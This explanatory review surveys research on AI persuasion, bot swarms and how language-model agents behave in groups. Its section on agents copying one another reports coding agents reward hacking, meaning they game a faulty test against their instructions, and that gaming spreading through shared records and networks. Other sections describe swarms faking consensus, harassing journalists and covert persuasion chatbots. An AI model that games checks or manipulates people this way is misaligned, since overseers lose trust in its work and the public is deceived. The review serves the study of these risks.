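People sometimes change their minds about things that matter to them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

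These people had a conversation with the AI, whereas someone on a platform can scroll past it. Laboratory experiments therefore probably exaggerate a bot's influence more because the design guarantees the bot an audience than because the choices are trivial.

#### Bots that change their methods

Most of the bots in the group experiments followed one fixed rule throughout. Schroeder and colleagues expect future influence campaigns to use "swarms" of AI agents with lasting identities and memories. These agents would pursue a shared goal while varying their tone, adjust to people's reactions, and work across several platforms with little supervision.

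Such agents could do more than the fixed bots. In the colour game, only one of nine combinations of bot noise and network position clearly helped. An agent that could try all nine might find it, so the average result for fixed bots could underestimate what an adaptive agent would achieve.

To adapt, an agent needs feedback on the outcome it is trying to change. It can count likes and replies within minutes, but a changed opinion or vote may leave no visible trace. An agent that learns from likes may become very good at attracting attention without changing anyone's mind.

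#### Agents that copy one another

The experimenters usually programmed each bot separately, so one bot could not pick up a new habit from another, but language-model agents can. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that wrote computer programs. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check. Each problem included a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and the instructions forbade writing code just to get past it. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

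Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record still cheated.

Vaid also placed agents in twelve networks of 256. In each network, one agent always cheated and 64 never did. The rest could see the code of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Across the experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

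Cheating spread readily on that problem, but none of the 3,055 agents working on another problem cheated. The network is again the independent unit, and the published totals imply that eight networks worked on the first problem and four on the second.

The experiments that varied what agents saw provide stronger evidence. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for one OpenAI model, from 9% to 86% for another and from 17% to 58% for a third. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

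No people took part, so we can't tell from these results how copying among agents would affect a group of people and agents. The results do show that an experiment with one agent can be a poor guide to what ten will do, because one agent's accidental choice may become the habit of most. Good behaviour can spread too. In teams with one cheater whose work carried no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when no one warned them, 12 when one honest teammate warned them, and 2 when two did.

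#### Eight weeks instead of half an hour

Over months, people may learn to recognise a bot, stop paying attention to it or come to trust it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

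Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that experiments in which people have to listen to a persuasive chatbot probably overstate the political risk.

This is good evidence against multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of days. It is weaker evidence that people adapt, because the chatbot could argue only when the user raised the topic, which many people may rarely have done. Each person also used a chatbot alone, without a group that could spread the effect or resist it.

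The results on Reddit may reflect a change in users over time. An earlier experiment there found that awards encouraged people to contribute, and Oda and colleagues suggest that users may have become more cautious and cynical since then. But the earlier experiment used anonymous awards and a larger sample, and Reddit has since changed its award system, so it is hard to tell whether the users changed.

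### How dangerous could swarms be?

Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms could make a minority opinion look like a broad consensus. If a hundred accounts with different writing styles agree, readers may think a hundred people reached the same judgement independently. The Twitter hashtag experiment supports part of this concern, because people seemed to respond to the number of distinct sources. Munger's rebukes worked best from accounts that looked white and popular, and both features were easy to fake.

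Besides persuading people, swarms could harass journalists or politicians until they withdraw from public life, or fill the web with false material that later language models are trained on. Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms, governments and users respond. They recommend labelling posts that probably come from a swarm, and looking for suspicious coordination between accounts instead of judging whether each post is true.

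Others are less worried about persuasion. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that political campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to very persuasive systems, yet there is no evidence of their success outside studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be difficult. The small effects on Reddit and in the eight-week experiment fit this view.

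But neither experiment tested many coordinated accounts that pass as people. One used an award, which is a very simple intervention, and the other used a private chatbot, which can't make an opinion look popular. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which relies on deception. A fake consensus is manipulation, so people who resist a chatbot's arguments may still be swayed by a fake consensus.

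A swarm might also do harm without changing anyone's opinion, for example by harassing a journalist until they leave a platform. In the two-party voting game, every group deadlocked when both parties had bots, so adding well-meaning bots to oppose malicious ones could make agreement harder.

The evidence so far gives more reason to worry about disruption than to expect large changes in political beliefs. The 2016 campaign doesn't settle the question, because people ran it and, as Schroeder and colleagues argue, cost and speed limited what they could try. But the claim that AI removes those limits and will therefore succeed is still a forecast.

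### A bloc that nobody planned

Agents can also act together without a common organiser. Thousands of people might each use an agent for their own work, and many of those agents could run on the same model. They might then respond to a new situation in the same way, much as the agents in the description game probably began with similar wording.

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 50% chance of recommending one of two names. If they choose independently, the share recommending the first name will typically be within about 2 percentage points of 50%. If every pair of choices has a correlation of 0.3, the typical deviation from 50% is about 27 points. By the design effect formula, the 1,000 agents then provide as much information as about three independent ones.

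If such agents made up 30% of a community, and nearly all of them preferred the same name and kept using it, they could have the effect of a committed minority even though nobody had recruited one. Some agents, however, may adapt too readily to keep using the name.

A bloc could also change direction suddenly. In Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when they were told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Among agents working in teams without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. If a company added a similar sentence to the instructions shared by all its agents, many might change their behaviour on the same day.

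Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues provide some evidence that agents vary less than people. On the grid, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 0.069 among agents and 0.170 among people. On the network with hubs, agents varied almost as much as people (0.148 versus 0.158). Similar rates also don't prove that agents act in unison, because two agents can each cooperate 30% of the time but in different rounds.

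Using several models might break up a bloc, since Claude Opus 5.5 resisted a cheat that other models copied. But different models can still share a weakness. Vaid found that accepted cheats spread with every OpenAI model tested and with two open models from other companies.

### Why simulated people are not enough yet

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested whether language-model agents could replace human participants, since researchers can't easily recruit a million people for six months. They had nine models play the same cooperation game as the people on the large networks. The models produced very different levels of cooperation, so a researcher's choice of model could determine the result.

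Of the nine models tested, Llama 4 came closest to the human average on the grid, so the researchers used it for the remaining tests. Its agents cooperated in 29% of their choices, compared with 37% for people. Cooperation fell early and then stabilised, as it did among people. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the model using the same human data.

The agents reached a similar average by responding differently to their neighbours. After defecting, people on the grid were more likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours had cooperated. The agents showed the opposite pattern. After cooperating, agents and people differed by an average of 39 percentage points in their chance of cooperating again.

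This matters especially for research on bots, because a bot influences people through their responses to it. Suppose a researcher adds a generous bot to a simulation in which defectors become less cooperative when their neighbours cooperate. The simulation could predict that the bot reduces cooperation, even if its average cooperation rate without bots exactly matches that of humans.

Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some results closer to the human data, but the agents still did not respond to their neighbours as people do. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that such simulations "cannot currently replace human experimentation". Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to compare them with people in the same way, including in groups that contain bots. Until then, simulations are most useful for deciding which experiments to run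 with people.
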